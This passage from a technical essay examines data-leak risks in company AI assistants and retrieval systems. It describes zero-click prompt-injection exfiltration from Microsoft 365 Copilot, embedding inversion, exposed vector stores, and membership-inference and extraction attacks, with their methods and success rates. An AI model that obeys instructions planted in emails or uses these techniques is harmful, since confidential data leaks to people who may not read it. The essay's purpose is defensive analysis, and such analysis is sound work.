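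Varonis also found CoSnitch, which TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* (August 2026) describes as an attack on the Copilot website, where people can connect personal accounts such as Gmail and Google Drive. The attack seems to concern Microsoft's general-purpose assistant, so it is weaker evidence about company permissions than the other three. One click exposed what the victim had told Copilot in the session, along with emails, stored files and calendar entries if they had connected those accounts. Varonis reported the flaw in December 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in mid-August 2026. Varonis found no sign of abuse.

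The most recent case is ReLeak, a set of three zero-click flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot that exposed confidential data from the work emails, chats and files Copilot could reach. Simonovich (2026) published them in *ReLeak* on December 3 for the security company Cato Networks. Cato had bought Aim Security in September 2025, so the same team found both ReLeak and EchoLeak. Faisal (2026) reports in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* that Cato disclosed the flaws to Microsoft between July 29 and August 20, and that Microsoft fixed them one at a time, on September 17, November 11 and November 15. Cato knows of no exploitation. Faisal also writes that Microsoft's defences against prompt injection stopped none of the three attacks.

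Microsoft repaired every one of these flaws and rated EchoLeak critical, so the flaws are not in doubt, even though all the finders sell security products and have a reason to make flaws sound alarming. "No known exploitation" is weaker evidence of safety for a zero-click attack than for an attack that victims can notice, because the victim has nothing odd to remember or report. Evidence of a theft would have to come from the logs of Microsoft or the victim's employer, if anyone knew what to look for.

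### A right to read and a safe destination

A retrieval check takes a person and a document and returns yes or no. Suppose a planted email reaches the finance director's inbox and she asks Copilot about the Leeds budget. The check correctly returns yes for the restructuring memo, because she is on its access list, and for the email, because it is addressed to her. The harm occurs afterwards, when part of the memo goes to someone who isn't on any access list. The check's inputs don't include where the content will go, so it can't block retrieval on that basis.

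Willison argues that this kind of theft needs three things in one system, which he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from an attacker, and a way to send data out. A permission check mainly affects the first, by limiting the private data to what one user may read. This protects a memo that Dana cannot open if an attacker takes control of Dana's assistant, but not if the attacker takes control of the chief executive's.

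A test of policy isolation, which researchers usually measure, would miss this leak. The query ran under the finance director's policy and returned only documents she is allowed to read, so the share of forbidden results is zero even though the memo is leaving the company. A test of the strict requirement would detect the leak if the tester treats the attacker as the observer, since he isn't allowed to read any of the company's documents.

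The team that found EchoLeak concluded that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data, as Abdullahi reports in *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. Taken literally, this rule would prevent an assistant from combining outsiders' email with confidential files in the same prompt. That would block a good deal of the ordinary work companies buy an assistant to do, such as comparing a supplier's emailed offer with an internal budget.

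Another approach is to restrict where data can be sent. Blocking every route out would make theft much harder even when the model follows an attacker's instructions, but Microsoft has had trouble doing this. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that a documented block on outgoing traffic failed in ReLeak. Faisal adds that each ability Microsoft gave Copilot after EchoLeak became a new way for data to leave.

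The blame for the prompt injection leaks, then, belongs to the parts of the product that let the model follow instructions in strangers' text and let data out, not to the permission check. Responsibility for oversharing is more divided. Microsoft warned in its 2024 guidance that users "might see" Copilot as exposing content that was overshared, which implies that the fault lies in the permissions. That is fair as a description of the check, but the same guidance says that Copilot uses all the data a user has access to, including broadly shared files she doesn't know about. Connecting the assistant to everything its user could open was a design decision, and companies had often set those permissions years earlier, when a file in the wrong folder would probably have gone unread.

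### Cleaning up first

Many administrators reply that a company should fix its permissions before it turns the assistant on. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Restricting Access is The Most Important Step in a Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) argues that restricting access early gives administrators time to set up the other controls, which will matter more as companies adopt AI agents. Microsoft recommends "just enough access", under which people can reach only the information their jobs require. If the planning folder had been open to only four people, Dana's question about her goals would have been harmless. Fixing the permissions also protects the memo from anyone who searches for it without an assistant.

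Microsoft currently advises administrators to change the default sharing link so that it works only for named people, and to hide the "Everyone except external users" group from the box where staff choose whom to share with. It also advises them to make sure that every site has an owner, archive unused sites, run reports to find sites open to large numbers of people, and ask the owners to review those sites.

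While the reviews are under way, administrators can apply two stopgaps. Restricted Access Control limits a site to a named group, and everyone else loses access, with or without Copilot. Restricted Content Discovery leaves the permissions alone but keeps the site's content out of Copilot and organisation-wide search. The content becomes hard to find again, but a colleague who has the link can still open the memo. In Microsoft's 2026 deployment material, administrators first find the risky sites, then temporarily limit Copilot there, and fix the permissions last, so companies can start using Copilot before the repairs are finished.

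The work can be large. Microsoft speaks of "hundreds or thousands" of SharePoint sites to assess. According to the consultancy EPC Group, administrators can start at most 1,000 site reviews a month from the main permissions report unless they write scripts, so a company with 5,000 sites would need five months just to send out the requests. The reports on sharing activity go back only 28 days, so they don't include folders that somebody opened to everyone in 2017 and then forgot. Administrators have to look for those in a separate report that covers every site regardless of activity.

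EPC Group also notes that since July 31, 2026, companies have been unable to turn on Restricted SharePoint Search, an older setting that limited Copilot's organisation-wide search to sites an administrator had approved. The supported replacement, Restricted Content Discovery, leaves a site visible until an administrator hides it. That is a worse default for a cautious company, because the sites nobody has thought about are the most likely to be overshared.

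The work continues after launch because staff upload files every day, and some will choose the wrong folder. Writing about its own use of Copilot, Microsoft says that accidents happen "even under the best circumstances" and that it scans for sensitive data its employees have overshared.

Better permissions would not have prevented the February 2026 error, which concerned emails in their senders' own folders. They help considerably against prompt injection, because they reduce the number of people through whom an attacker can reach a document. Suppose an attack has one chance in a thousand of succeeding against any given employee, independently of the others. The chance that at least one attack reaches the memo is about 0.3% if only the three executives can read it, and more than 99% (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰) if all 5,000 employees can.

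The remaining 0.3% comes from people who need the memo, so a permissions review will not remove their access. They are also likely targets, since senior staff can read the most sensitive files and receive a lot of mail from strangers. For a few documents of this kind, the company can use an encrypting label that grants VIEW without EXTRACT. Copilot would then not return the memo's contents to the finance director or to anyone who had planted instructions in her inbox. She could still open and read the memo, but she could not get a summary of it from Copilot.

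## Embeddings as readable copies of documents

The permission check does not stop someone who reaches the vector store directly, such as an employee of the company that hosts it or an intruder on the network. If the store keeps each chunk's text beside its vector, that person can read the restructuring memo. Some companies therefore send the host only the embeddings and keep the text on their own servers. This protects the memo only if nobody can turn an embedding back into words.

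### Why the numbers give the text away

An embedding model, also called an encoder, gives the same text practically the same vector every time, and two different texts hardly ever share one. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) treats exceptions as rare enough to ignore. Suppose one chunk of the memo reads "The Leeds office will close in March, with the loss of forty jobs." Anyone who has its vector and can use the encoder can guess the text, embed the guess and compare the two vectors. If their cosine similarity is exactly 1, the guess is right.

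Password systems store a scrambled form of each password, called a hash, and a thief can test guesses against it. An attacker can test guesses against a stolen embedding in the same way, and can also measure how close each guess is, which a hash does not allow. "The Leeds office will close in June" lands nearer the true vector than "The canteen will close in June", so the attacker can improve a guess step by step. An encoder cannot lose this property and stay useful, because similarity search depends on it.

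The vector also has more than enough space to hold the text. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small produces 1,536 numbers, which take up 6,144 bytes at four bytes each, while the Leeds sentence takes up 66 bytes.

### Getting the text back

Recovering a text from its embedding is called embedding inversion. Before 2023, researchers could recover at best an unordered set of likely words. Vec2Text, a method by Morris and colleagues, recovered whole sentences. One language model drafts a text from the stolen vector, and a second repeatedly corrects the draft by comparing the draft's vector with the stolen one. The attacker also needs the ability to run texts through the encoder and a few million public texts for training, but not the encoder's weights. Embedding five million training passages cost about $35 at OpenAI's 2023 prices.

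The researchers tested the method on Wikipedia passages of 32 tokens, about two dozen words, embedded with an open encoder called GTR-base. None of the first drafts matched the original text exactly. After 50 rounds of correction, 41% did, and when the method also kept several candidate texts at each round, 92% did. With OpenAI's encoder of the time, the method exactly recovered 61% of 32-token passages and 8% of passages that averaged 81 tokens, although most of the individual words in the longer passages were still correct.

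Morris and colleagues also tested the attack on hospital notes, a kind of text it had not been trained on. They cut the notes to 32 tokens, and other researchers had already replaced the patients' names with invented ones. The attack recovered 89% of full names but only 26% of the notes word for word. For a confidential document, the recovery of names matters more, since a reader who learns the name and the gist has learned most of what the access list was protecting.

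Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, reran the experiments with the published models and reproduced the main results with minor discrepancies. They confirmed that the attack weakens as texts grow longer. They also used it to recover a fraction of the passwords from a real leak, though passwords have little meaning for an encoder to capture.

Newer commercial encoders are vulnerable too. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained Vec2Text against OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, with GTR-base for comparison. They used 800 texts of each of five kinds, each 60 to 80 characters long, about the length of the Leeds sentence. The table gives the share of texts the attack recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

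| Kind of text | OpenAI | Mistral | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and instructions about health | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| The same instructions, paraphrased | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia sentences | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

These rates probably understate what a determined attacker could do. The researchers allowed five rounds of correction and kept only one candidate, while Morris and colleagues had more than doubled exact recovery by keeping several. However, Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how much of the attack's success came from good guessing. A language model can fill in common health question patterns, such as "What are the symptoms of…", without the embedding, but the pattern alone does not reveal which disease the question names. Training the attacks on all three encoders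 took about 773 GPU hours, which a small company could rent.

None of these tests used texts longer than 128 tokens, and many systems use longer chunks. On news articles cut to 128 tokens, the 2023 attack scored 52 out of 100 for overlap with the original words. A paragraph of the memo recovered from its embedding would probably contain errors, but it could still mention Leeds and a closure. Some developers split documents into short paragraphs or single sentences to make search more precise, which also makes inversion easier.

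Attackers also need less preparation than they did in 2023. *Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no training and no sample of the victim's documents. A ready-made language model proposes sentences, and the attacker scores them by querying the encoder. *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) describes a method that reconstructs text from the vector alone, without re-embedding guesses, so the encoder's operator would see no burst of queries. All the attacks reviewed in *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) need either use of the encoder or a leaked set of texts with their vectors. A company could deny attackers use of the encoder by training its own and never publishing it, but popular encoders are free to download or open to any paying customer.

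Adding random noise to each vector before storing it is a weak defence for sensitive documents such as personnel files, because it works only while the attacker does not know about it. In Morris and colleagues' test, a small amount of noise cut the quality of the recovered text to 13% of its former level and reduced search quality by about 2%. Seputis and colleagues got a similar benefit from quantization, which means storing each number less precisely, in 8 bits. Both tests used attacks trained on unaltered vectors. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes an attack that first trains a network to remove the noise and then trains the inverter on the denoised vectors.

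In *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026), however, inversion failed to recover meaningful words from embeddings that each combined four tokens and then had noise added. But the attack had not been trained to handle the noise, and the system produced a sequence of vectors for each text, whereas an ordinary store keeps one vector per chunk.

### Stores that anyone can open

Vector databases often hold the original text and other records beside the vectors, according to NHIMG's *Vector database exposure is turning AI data stores into breach paths*, a summary of research by the security company Orca. Most intruders will therefore not need to invert the embeddings.

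UpGuard, a security company, examined 1,170 internet-facing databases running Chroma, a popular open-source vector store, and found that 406 exposed some data. Chroma can be run without a sign-in, which lets strangers read and even change the contents. Orca Security says every major vector database supports authentication, and it blames exposed databases on a habit of experimenting first, which leaves trial systems running long after the trial. If a developer at Dana's company copies the document index to a test server to compare two encoders, the copy includes the memo's chunks. Their access labels don't protect them there, because only the assistant's search checks those labels.

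Turning on authentication has not always protected vector stores. In May 2026, ThaiCERT's *Critical ChromaDB Vulnerability Could Allow Attackers to Take Over Servers* warned of a flaw that let attackers run their own code on exposed Chroma servers without signing in. Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-45829* explains that the server performed the dangerous operation before it finished checking the requester's identity, and reports that about 73% of internet-facing installations ran a vulnerable version when researchers disclosed the flaw. Milvus, another open-source vector store, had a comparable flaw. According to *CVE-2026-26190*, a record from Croatia's computer emergency team, CERT.hr, versions before 2.5.27 and 2.6.10 exposed all database operations, including credential management, on a management port with no authentication.

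These figures count databases that a stranger could have read or taken over, whether or not anyone did. The basic remedy is to require sign-in, keep the database off the public internet and install updates promptly. These measures don't protect the company from its hosting provider, which has legitimate access to the machines.

### Building the permission into the vector

Several research groups have tried to enforce permissions through the vectors themselves. Nouyep and colleagues call this search-preserving geometric access control. Documents with the same access rules form a policy, and a trusted server holds a secret transformation for each policy, which it applies to the documents' embeddings before sending them to the vector store. When a user asks a question, the server transforms the query to match a policy the user is authorised for, so the query lands near documents under that policy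 and far from the rest. The store needs no permission labels or metadata filtering.

In a simplified version, the server turns an embedding e into

v′ = N([R_p e ; M a_p])

Here R_p is a secret rotation for policy p. It changes a vector's direction but preserves lengths and the angles between vectors it rotates. The anchor a_p is a vector of length 1 that marks the policy, and the server appends it as extra coordinates. M sets the anchor's weight, and N scales the result back to length 1. The anchors of different policies are at right angles, so their inner product is 0.

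For a query and a document under the same policy, the two rotations cancel out and the anchors contribute M², so the similarity is

(e_q · e + M²) / (1 + M²)

If the document is under a different policy p′, the anchors contribute nothing, and the similarity is

(R_p e_q · R_p′ e) / (1 + M²)

All the embeddings have length 1, so the inner product of any two lies between −1 and 1. The lowest possible score for a same-policy match is therefore (M² − 1)/(1 + M²), and the highest possible score for a match across policies is 1/(1 + M²). The first is larger when M² > 2, and both are 1/3 when M² = 2.

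At M = 2, same-policy similarity is at least (4 − 1)/5 = 3/5, and cross-policy similarity is at most 1/5. Suppose Dana's question has a cosine of 0.9 with the memo and 0.1 with a sales document about delivery vans. Under the sales policy, the van document scores (0.1 + 4)/5 = 0.82, and the memo scores at most 0.2. Documents within her own policy are still ranked by relevance. For example, a sales document with a cosine of 0.7 scores 0.94.

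The proof is only about ranking, and ranking alone does not exclude any documents. If Dana's policy covers three documents and the system retrieves ten results, the other seven will come from other policies unless the system also rejects low scores. The scheme also becomes unwieldy with many policies, because mutually perpendicular anchors need at least one extra coordinate per policy. A company with 5,000 different access lists would add at least 5,000 numbers to each vector.

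The server can instead omit the anchor and give each policy its own random rotation. Similarities across policies then cluster around zero, with a spread of about 1/√d for vectors of d numbers, or 0.05 at d = 384. This makes a forbidden match very unlikely but no longer guarantees that none will occur.

### Four properties, one of which holds

Nouyep and colleagues distinguish four properties that a company might expect from a secret transformation, one of which is keeping forbidden documents out of search results.

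| Property | What it requires | How the study measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy isolation | A query authorised under one policy retrieves documents under that policy and not another | Query violation rate: the share of queries with at least one unauthorised document in the top results. Unauthorized chunk rate: the share of retrieved chunks that are unauthorised |
| Representation confidentiality | Nobody can readily recover the original embedding from the transformed one | Number of known examples an attacker needs |
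| Query forgery resistance | A user cannot construct a query that works under a policy she is not authorised for | Number of known examples an attacker needs |
| Policy-membership hiding | Someone who can see the store cannot reliably tell which policy a stored vector belongs to | Agreement between automatic clustering and the true policies |

The researchers ran the original developers' code for three mechanisms. Trans-RAG gives each policy a secret rotation, then adds noise and applies a slightly nonlinear function. Key-parametrized augmentation uses one rotation for all policies and separates them with an anchor. Distance-comparison-preserving encryption (DCPE), which its designers did not intend as access control, rearranges the coordinates according to a secret key, scales them and adds noise. The researchers also combined the first two mechanisms, and they used three encoders, with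 384, 768 and 1,024 dimensions.

The isolation test divided 3,600 medical documents equally among nine artificial policies. Without any protection, every query returned at least one unauthorised document, and 86% of the retrieved chunks were unauthorised. The 86% mostly reflects the set-up, because with nine equal policies a search that ignores permissions should return about eight forbidden chunks in nine. All the mechanisms eliminated unauthorised results in three runs with different random seeds. They also found as many of the relevant permitted documents as a perfect filter applied before the search. Each policy had 400 documents, so the test did not cover policies with too few documents to fill the results.

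The other three properties failed.

| Mechanism | Pairs needed to recover embeddings | Pairs needed to forge queries | Clustering score for policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 300 | – | 0.00 |
| Trans-RAG | 300 to 400 | 500 to 1,800 | 1.00 |
| Key-parametrized augmentation | 200 to 300 | 200 to 300 | 1.00 |
| DCPE | 300 to 400 | 500 to 1,200 | 0.97 to 1.00 |
| Trans-RAG and augmentation combined | 200 to 400 | 500 to 1,800 | 1.00 |

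Each pair consists of an original embedding and its transformed version. With enough pairs, an attacker can estimate the transformation by ordinary least squares, the method used to fit a line through points. This can take fewer pairs than the vector has numbers, because real embeddings vary mainly along a few hundred directions. In the 1,024-number encoder, 291 directions account for 90% of the variation, and a larger encoder made recovery only slightly harder. In the first row of the table, where there is no transformation to learn, the same procedure still needs 300 pairs, so the secret transformation added almost nothing to the attacker's work.

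The study counted embeddings as "recovered" if searching with them returned at least 80% of the same top ten results as searching with the true ones. With Trans-RAG and DCPE, noise kept agreement from rising above 94%, however many pairs the attacker had. The researchers did not invert the recovered embeddings into text, and the remaining noise might hinder that step.

The results that use aligned pairs rest on a strong assumption. The attacker is a legitimate user who is authorised under one policy and wants documents under another. Nouyep and colleagues assume that she gets aligned pairs for the forbidden policy by colluding with the company that hosts the store. By their definition, the host has only transformed vectors, so the originals must come from somewhere else, such as documents she could read before she lost access. Forgery also requires that she can send a query she constructed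 herself straight to the store, bypassing the trusted server. The researchers present this as a test of how much protection remains once such information leaks, and do not claim that such leaks are normal. A company whose host is honest and whose store accepts queries only from its own server would not face either attack.

Breaking key-parametrized augmentation takes much less collusion. All policies use the same rotation, so a user can learn it from her own documents. She then needs only one pair from the forbidden policy to recover that policy's anchor.

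The clustering result requires no collusion. The host alone, with no keys or pairs, can group the stored vectors with a standard algorithm, and the groups match the true policies almost perfectly (in the table, 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance). Embeddings from one encoder tend to share an average direction, and each policy's secret key moves that average to a different place, so the groups separate. The host of Dana's company could therefore see that a new, very small policy had appeared in January and that its documents were growing in number, without reading any of them. The access control creates this leak, which unprotected embeddings do not have.

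Nouyep and colleagues suggest that the trusted server authenticate each transformed query so the store can reject forgeries, and that companies change the keys regularly to limit how many pairs any one transformation exposes. They have not tested either measure. For companies that mainly need to keep embeddings unreadable, they suggest cryptography.

### Searching encrypted vectors

Ordinary encryption destroys the similarities that search depends on, but several schemes get around this. *A Unified Benchmark for Privacy-preserving Vector Search* (Kermarrec, Randl and colleagues, 2026) compared four of them with plain search on the same machine and the same collection of web passages. All used an index that sorts vectors into clusters and compares a question only with the vectors in the nearest few clusters. The speeds below are for all 8.8 million passages at a recall of 0.9, except for Tiptoe,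 which never reached that recall and whose speed is estimated from a smaller test.

| Scheme | What the server can learn | Questions per second | Data returned per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain search | Everything | 48.7 | 80 bytes |
| SAP | Which stored items are similar, and which clusters a question touches | 53.4 | 80 bytes |
| EMVP | Which clusters a question touches | 12.0 | 126 MB |
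| BNTM | Which clusters a question touches | 1.1 | 1.6 MB |
| Tiptoe | Neither the contents nor the cluster | About 0.02 (estimate) | 74 KB |

SAP is a form of DCPE, one of the mechanisms in the study above. It multiplies each vector by a secret factor and adds noise, so the server can compare encrypted vectors as if they were plain ones. SAP appears to have no performance penalty, but the benchmark ran it by default with the noise set to zero. The researchers say that scaling without noise is insecure because an attacker could recover the exact geometry of the collection. Adding noise would lower recall but would not slow the search.

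EMVP and BNTM encrypt vectors so that the server cannot distinguish them from random data. The server calculates encrypted scores, and the client decrypts and ranks them. With EMVP, the server returns 126 MB for each question, which takes about one second to send over a gigabit connection. That is tolerable inside a data centre but impractical on a phone. BNTM sends much less data and lets the client detect a server that returns false results, but it spends most of its time decoding on the client. BNTM's inventors published no exact security parameters, so the strength of the version tested in the benchmark could not be certified.

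Tiptoe hides even the choice of cluster by making the server compute over the whole collection for every question. Kermarrec and colleagues estimate that this takes 46 seconds per question at full size. In their tests on 100,000 passages, Tiptoe's recall was only 0.28, partly because it searches a single cluster. To keep the comparison equal, they left out extensions that Tiptoe's designers use to improve recall.

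Moving from a graph index such as HNSW to EMVP might slow search by more than the factor of four in the table. Graph indexes are often faster on ordinary processors, but none of the three fully encrypted schemes can use them, because the path through the graph depends on data that the server must not see.

More general encryption requires far more computation. Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate on data without decrypting it, but *GoldenRetriever* (2026) reports that picking the top few results this way can take more than 10,000 seconds per question, even for modest collections. The paper's method instead returns everything above a fixed similarity threshold, which avoids the ranking. *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Retrieval Augmented Generation with Distance-Preserving Encryption* (2026) aims to improve on lighter schemes such as SAP. Its scheme lets the server compare distances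 for a search while obscuring how the stored vectors relate to each other, which is the main thing SAP reveals.

All four schemes in the benchmark protect the owner of a collection from the server. They assume one trusted client who holds the keys and may read everything. Dana's company as a whole fits that description, but an individual employee like Dana does not. If every employee's assistant used the same key, Dana could still read the memo even though the host could not. The company would need to check permissions on its own side or give separate groups of readers separate keys.

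Zhou, Feng and Yang (2025), in *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, take the second route. Their system, SAG, encrypts both the text and the embeddings with a user's keys before storing them. When the user asks a question, the system checks her identity, decrypts all her private chunks, adds the public ones and runs an ordinary search over the combined set. An intruder who copied an open database would get only encrypted data for the private part.

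The researchers prove that this is as hard to break as AES, a standard cipher, if the attacker sees only what is on the disk. Keys and intermediate results must stay in trusted hardware, a protected area of a processor that other software cannot read. They also report that ten attacks designed to extract private content, including two inversion methods, had a success rate of zero on four datasets. This is expected, because a user who fails the identity check can search only public documents.

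SAG needs more computation as the number of private chunks grows, because the system decrypts all of them before each search. In one version each chunk holds the key to the next, so the system must decrypt them in order. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the design fits poorly with indexes that many users share, and most company documents are shared that way. For the memo's three permitted readers, the company would have to store three encrypted copies, or create a shared key and replace it whenever it removed a reader. Encryption no longer protects the memo's chunks once the system has decrypted them and put them into a prompt.

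## Inferring which documents are in an index

Someone without direct access to the vector store can still learn what is in it by asking the assistant questions. In a membership inference attack on a retrieval index, the attacker already has a document and wants to know whether the index contains it. She asks the assistant about the document's subject and judges from its answers, without seeing any search results, scores or embeddings.

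Extraction is a different attack, in which the attacker lacks the text and tries to make the assistant reveal it. Membership inference on training data is different again, because it concerns a model's weights and not an index. Tests of that kind usually depend on a model finding the texts from its training less surprising than new ones, and a RAG system does not train on the documents it searches. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Is Believing*, tried four such tests on RAG systems, and their AUC was between 0.49 and 0.58. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that a test gives a randomly chosen present document a higher score than a randomly chosen absent one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. (Training-data tests do have a use in auditing fine-tuned adapters.)

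### What existence alone reveals

Suppose somebody leaves an unsigned printout of the restructuring memo in the kitchen of the Leeds office. Dana reads it but can't tell whether it is genuine. If the assistant's answers show that the company's index holds the same document, she learns that the proposal is real, even though the assistant hasn't revealed any text she hadn't already read.

The presence of a patient's record in a medical index can reveal an illness, as Li and colleagues point out. Guan, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *E-MIA*, add that a document's presence can expose business intelligence. Testing whether a document is in an index can also help its owner. According to Anderson, Amit and Goldsteen (2024), in *Is My Data in Your Retrieval Database?*, an owner of proprietary documents could use such a test in a legal case to show that a company had put the documents into its system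 without permission.

Under the strict requirement, Dana's assistant fails if she can tell it apart from one that never held the memo. Membership inference is an attempt to tell them apart. The attackers in the published studies have the full text of the document, which Dana usually lacks, so their results do not show how much she could learn if she had only heard a rumour of it.

### How the tests work

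The earliest attack, by Anderson and colleagues, asks the model whether a passage is in the material it received and relies on its yes-or-no answer. They put 8,000 medical questions into one index and 8,000 emails from the energy company Enron into another, and kept 2,000 of each out. Across three language models, the attack detected 42% to 100% of the indexed documents, but it also wrongly flagged 10% to 61% of those left out. If the attacker could see the probabilities the model assigned to its words, which few products show, the attack detected 22% to 85% of the indexed documents with no false positives.

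Li and colleagues' test, S²MIA, puts part of a document in the question and measures how closely the assistant's answer resembles the rest. It also used the model's word probabilities and reached an AUC of 0.77 to 0.89. Without the probabilities, the AUC in one setting fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Another test from 2024 hides words in the document and counts how many the assistant restores.

These three tests need odd-looking questions. *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Naseh, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports that a language model instructed to spot such questions caught 63% to 100% of them. The paper's own test, the Interrogation Attack, asks 30 ordinary questions per document that the assistant is unlikely to answer correctly without that document. An answer of "I don't know" counts as evidence that the document is not in the index. The detector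 caught about 1% of these questions, and a test cost the attacker less than two cents per document.

They tested the new attack on three public collections of scientific and medical papers, using 1,000 documents in the index and 1,000 absent from it for each collection, with four language models. At a 1% false positive rate, it detected 26% to 91% of the documents present, which the paper describes as about twice the earlier rate. Averaged over the twelve combinations of collection and model, the new attack detected 62% and the masked-word test 37%, though the masked-word test did better in two of the twelve.

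Two attacks from May 2026 use the same three collections. In *Five Queries Are Enough*, Nguyen, Ma and colleagues (2026) ask five broad questions and check whether individual statements in the answers follow logically from the target document. Guan and colleagues ask the assistant questions, 28 by default, about checkable details such as dates, names and definitions, and use its score as evidence of whether the document is in the index.

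| Test | Questions per document | Present documents detected at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| S²MIA (Li and colleagues, 2024) | 1 | 2% to 28%, as measured by Naseh and colleagues |
| Masked words (2024) | 1 | 14% to 80%, as measured by Naseh and colleagues |
| Interrogation Attack (Naseh and colleagues, 2025) | 30 | 26% to 91% |
| MEntA (Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) | 5 | 31% to 91% |
| E-MIA (Guan and colleagues, 2026) | 28 | 91% to 99.8% |

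Nguyen and colleagues report a large improvement over the Interrogation Attack, but they limited that attack to five questions. With that limit, it detected nothing at a 1% false positive rate in eleven of twelve settings. Five yes-or-no answers allow only a few possible scores, and if more than 1% of absent documents get the top score, no threshold that flags any documents can keep the false positive rate to 1%. With its full 30 questions, the older attack's results covered almost the same range as the new one's, so the new attack's main advantage is that it needs a sixth as many questions.

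The exam results are much higher than the rest. A detail such as an exact date is hard to guess, which probably explains part of the gap. But all three collections consist of research papers, which are full of such details. Naseh and colleagues expect their attack to do poorly on documents that are very short or generic. They found that false alarms occurred when the index held a similar document or when the model could already answer the question without the document. A language model is less likely to have been trained on a company's memos than on published medical research, so the second cause should matter less inside a company. Similar documents could cause more false alarms there, because companies produce many near-identical contracts and reports.

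### What a detection rate means

Suppose a hypothetical test detects 20% of the documents in an index and wrongly flags 1% of those that are absent. An attacker runs it on 100,000 documents, 100 of which are in the index. The test correctly flags 20 of those 100 and wrongly flags 999 of the 99,900 absent documents, so about 2% of its 1,019 flags are correct.

Better detection helps only a little. If a test found 99.8% of the documents in the index, as in the best exam result, and had the same false-positive rate, only about 9% of the documents it flagged would actually be there. The attacker would also have to send the assistant 2.8 million questions.

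In the studies, half of the tested documents were present, and there the hypothetical test would be right in 95% of its alarms (20 ÷ 21). The difference comes entirely from what the attacker could assume beforehand:

odds after an alarm = odds before × (true-positive rate ÷ false-positive rate)

The last factor is 20 for the hypothetical test. Dana might think her printed memo is equally likely to be genuine or a hoax, so her odds start at 1 to 1, and an alarm raises them to 20 to 1. Even a weak test can therefore be very informative for someone who has one document and good reason to suspect it is in the index, while a strong test is of little use for searching a long list.

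Measured false-positive rates are uncertain. In a test of 1,000 documents that are not in the index, a measured rate of 1% means ten false alarms, which is compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 1.8%. Repeating the test on the same document does not remove many errors, because a similar document in the index will cause the same false alarm each time.

### Whether a permission filter stops it

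The attacks depend on retrieving the target document, which the attacker's questions can do in these experiments because every user searches the same index. Anderson and colleagues found that the search retrieved over 95% of the target documents that were in the index. In Naseh and colleagues' tests, about 93% or more of the questions retrieved the target.

These tests all rely on the assistant's answer. If a filter removes the memo's chunks before the system builds Dana's prompt, the answer cannot depend directly on the memo. For Dana, a test should therefore flag the memo no more often than it flags documents that are not in the index. This follows from how the attacks work, but these studies did not measure it. A company could check by running one of the published tests from two accounts, one that may read the document and one that may not.

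Correct answers don't always mean that the assistant retrieved the memo for Dana. If she is allowed to read an email that repeats half of the memo, the assistant will answer many of the questions correctly from the email. She will also get many correct answers if the system serves her a summary or cached answer generated with someone else's access.

The filter also does nothing where everyone has the same access by design. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of Ada Health, whose symptom checker draws on a private clinical knowledge base that users reach only through a chat window. All users may benefit from the documents, and none has a permission that a filter could check.

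Much the same reasoning applies to extraction. Xu and colleagues' survey of attacks on RAG classes 16 of 64 attack papers as inferring or extracting private content. *LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared six extraction attacks with 200 questions each, on fourteen language models in all. The results depended heavily on the model. On the Enron emails, one attack obtained 88.3% of the maximum number of chunks it could have extracted with Gemini 3 Flash, but only 6.8% with DeepSeek-V3, where a different attack reached 64.4%. Models that followed instructions better tended to leak more. *Connect the Dots* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used harmless-looking questions and covered 66.8% of a collection on average within 1,000 questions. It counts a document as covered once the system has retrieved it, even if the answer reveals only a sentence or two. In both studies, the attacker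 is a user whose questions can reach any document in the index. With a correct filter, an account could extract only what its owner may read, though that can still be a great deal in an overshared library.

### Counts and rankings

Even when a filter keeps the memo out of the prompt, the memo can still affect what Dana sees. The simplest signal is a short list of results, which occurs when the system removes restricted documents after searching and doesn't search further to replace them. If a question about the Leeds canteen returns ten sources and a question about the Leeds lease returns three, Dana can guess that the company has documents about the lease that she isn't allowed to read. Unlike the tests above, this doesn't require her to have a copy of any of them. The signal is noisy for someone who has access to few documents, because nearly all of her searches return short lists.

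Rankings can leak information as well. In 2005, Büttcher and Clarke studied computers on which many users share one search index (*A Security Model for Full-Text File System Search in Multi-User Environments*). Under their standard, which is close to the strict requirement, no aspect of a search result, including its order, should depend on files the user cannot read. They showed that the obvious design of ranking all the files and then removing the forbidden ones does not meet this standard.

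The reason lies in how keyword search weighs words. The ranking formula they studied, BM25, gives a rare word more weight than a common one. The weight of a word T is

w = log(|F| ÷ |F_T|)

where |F| is the number of files in the system and |F_T| is the number that contain T. Both counts include files that the user may not read, and the weight affects the scores of the files that she may. Suppose the system holds 100,000 files and 10 contain the word "redundancy". The weight is log(10,000), or about 9.2. If the human resources department writes ten more, it falls to log(5,000), or about 8.5. Dana has a note of her own that contains the word, and its score for that search drops by about 7.5%, although she has changed nothing and can see none of the new files.

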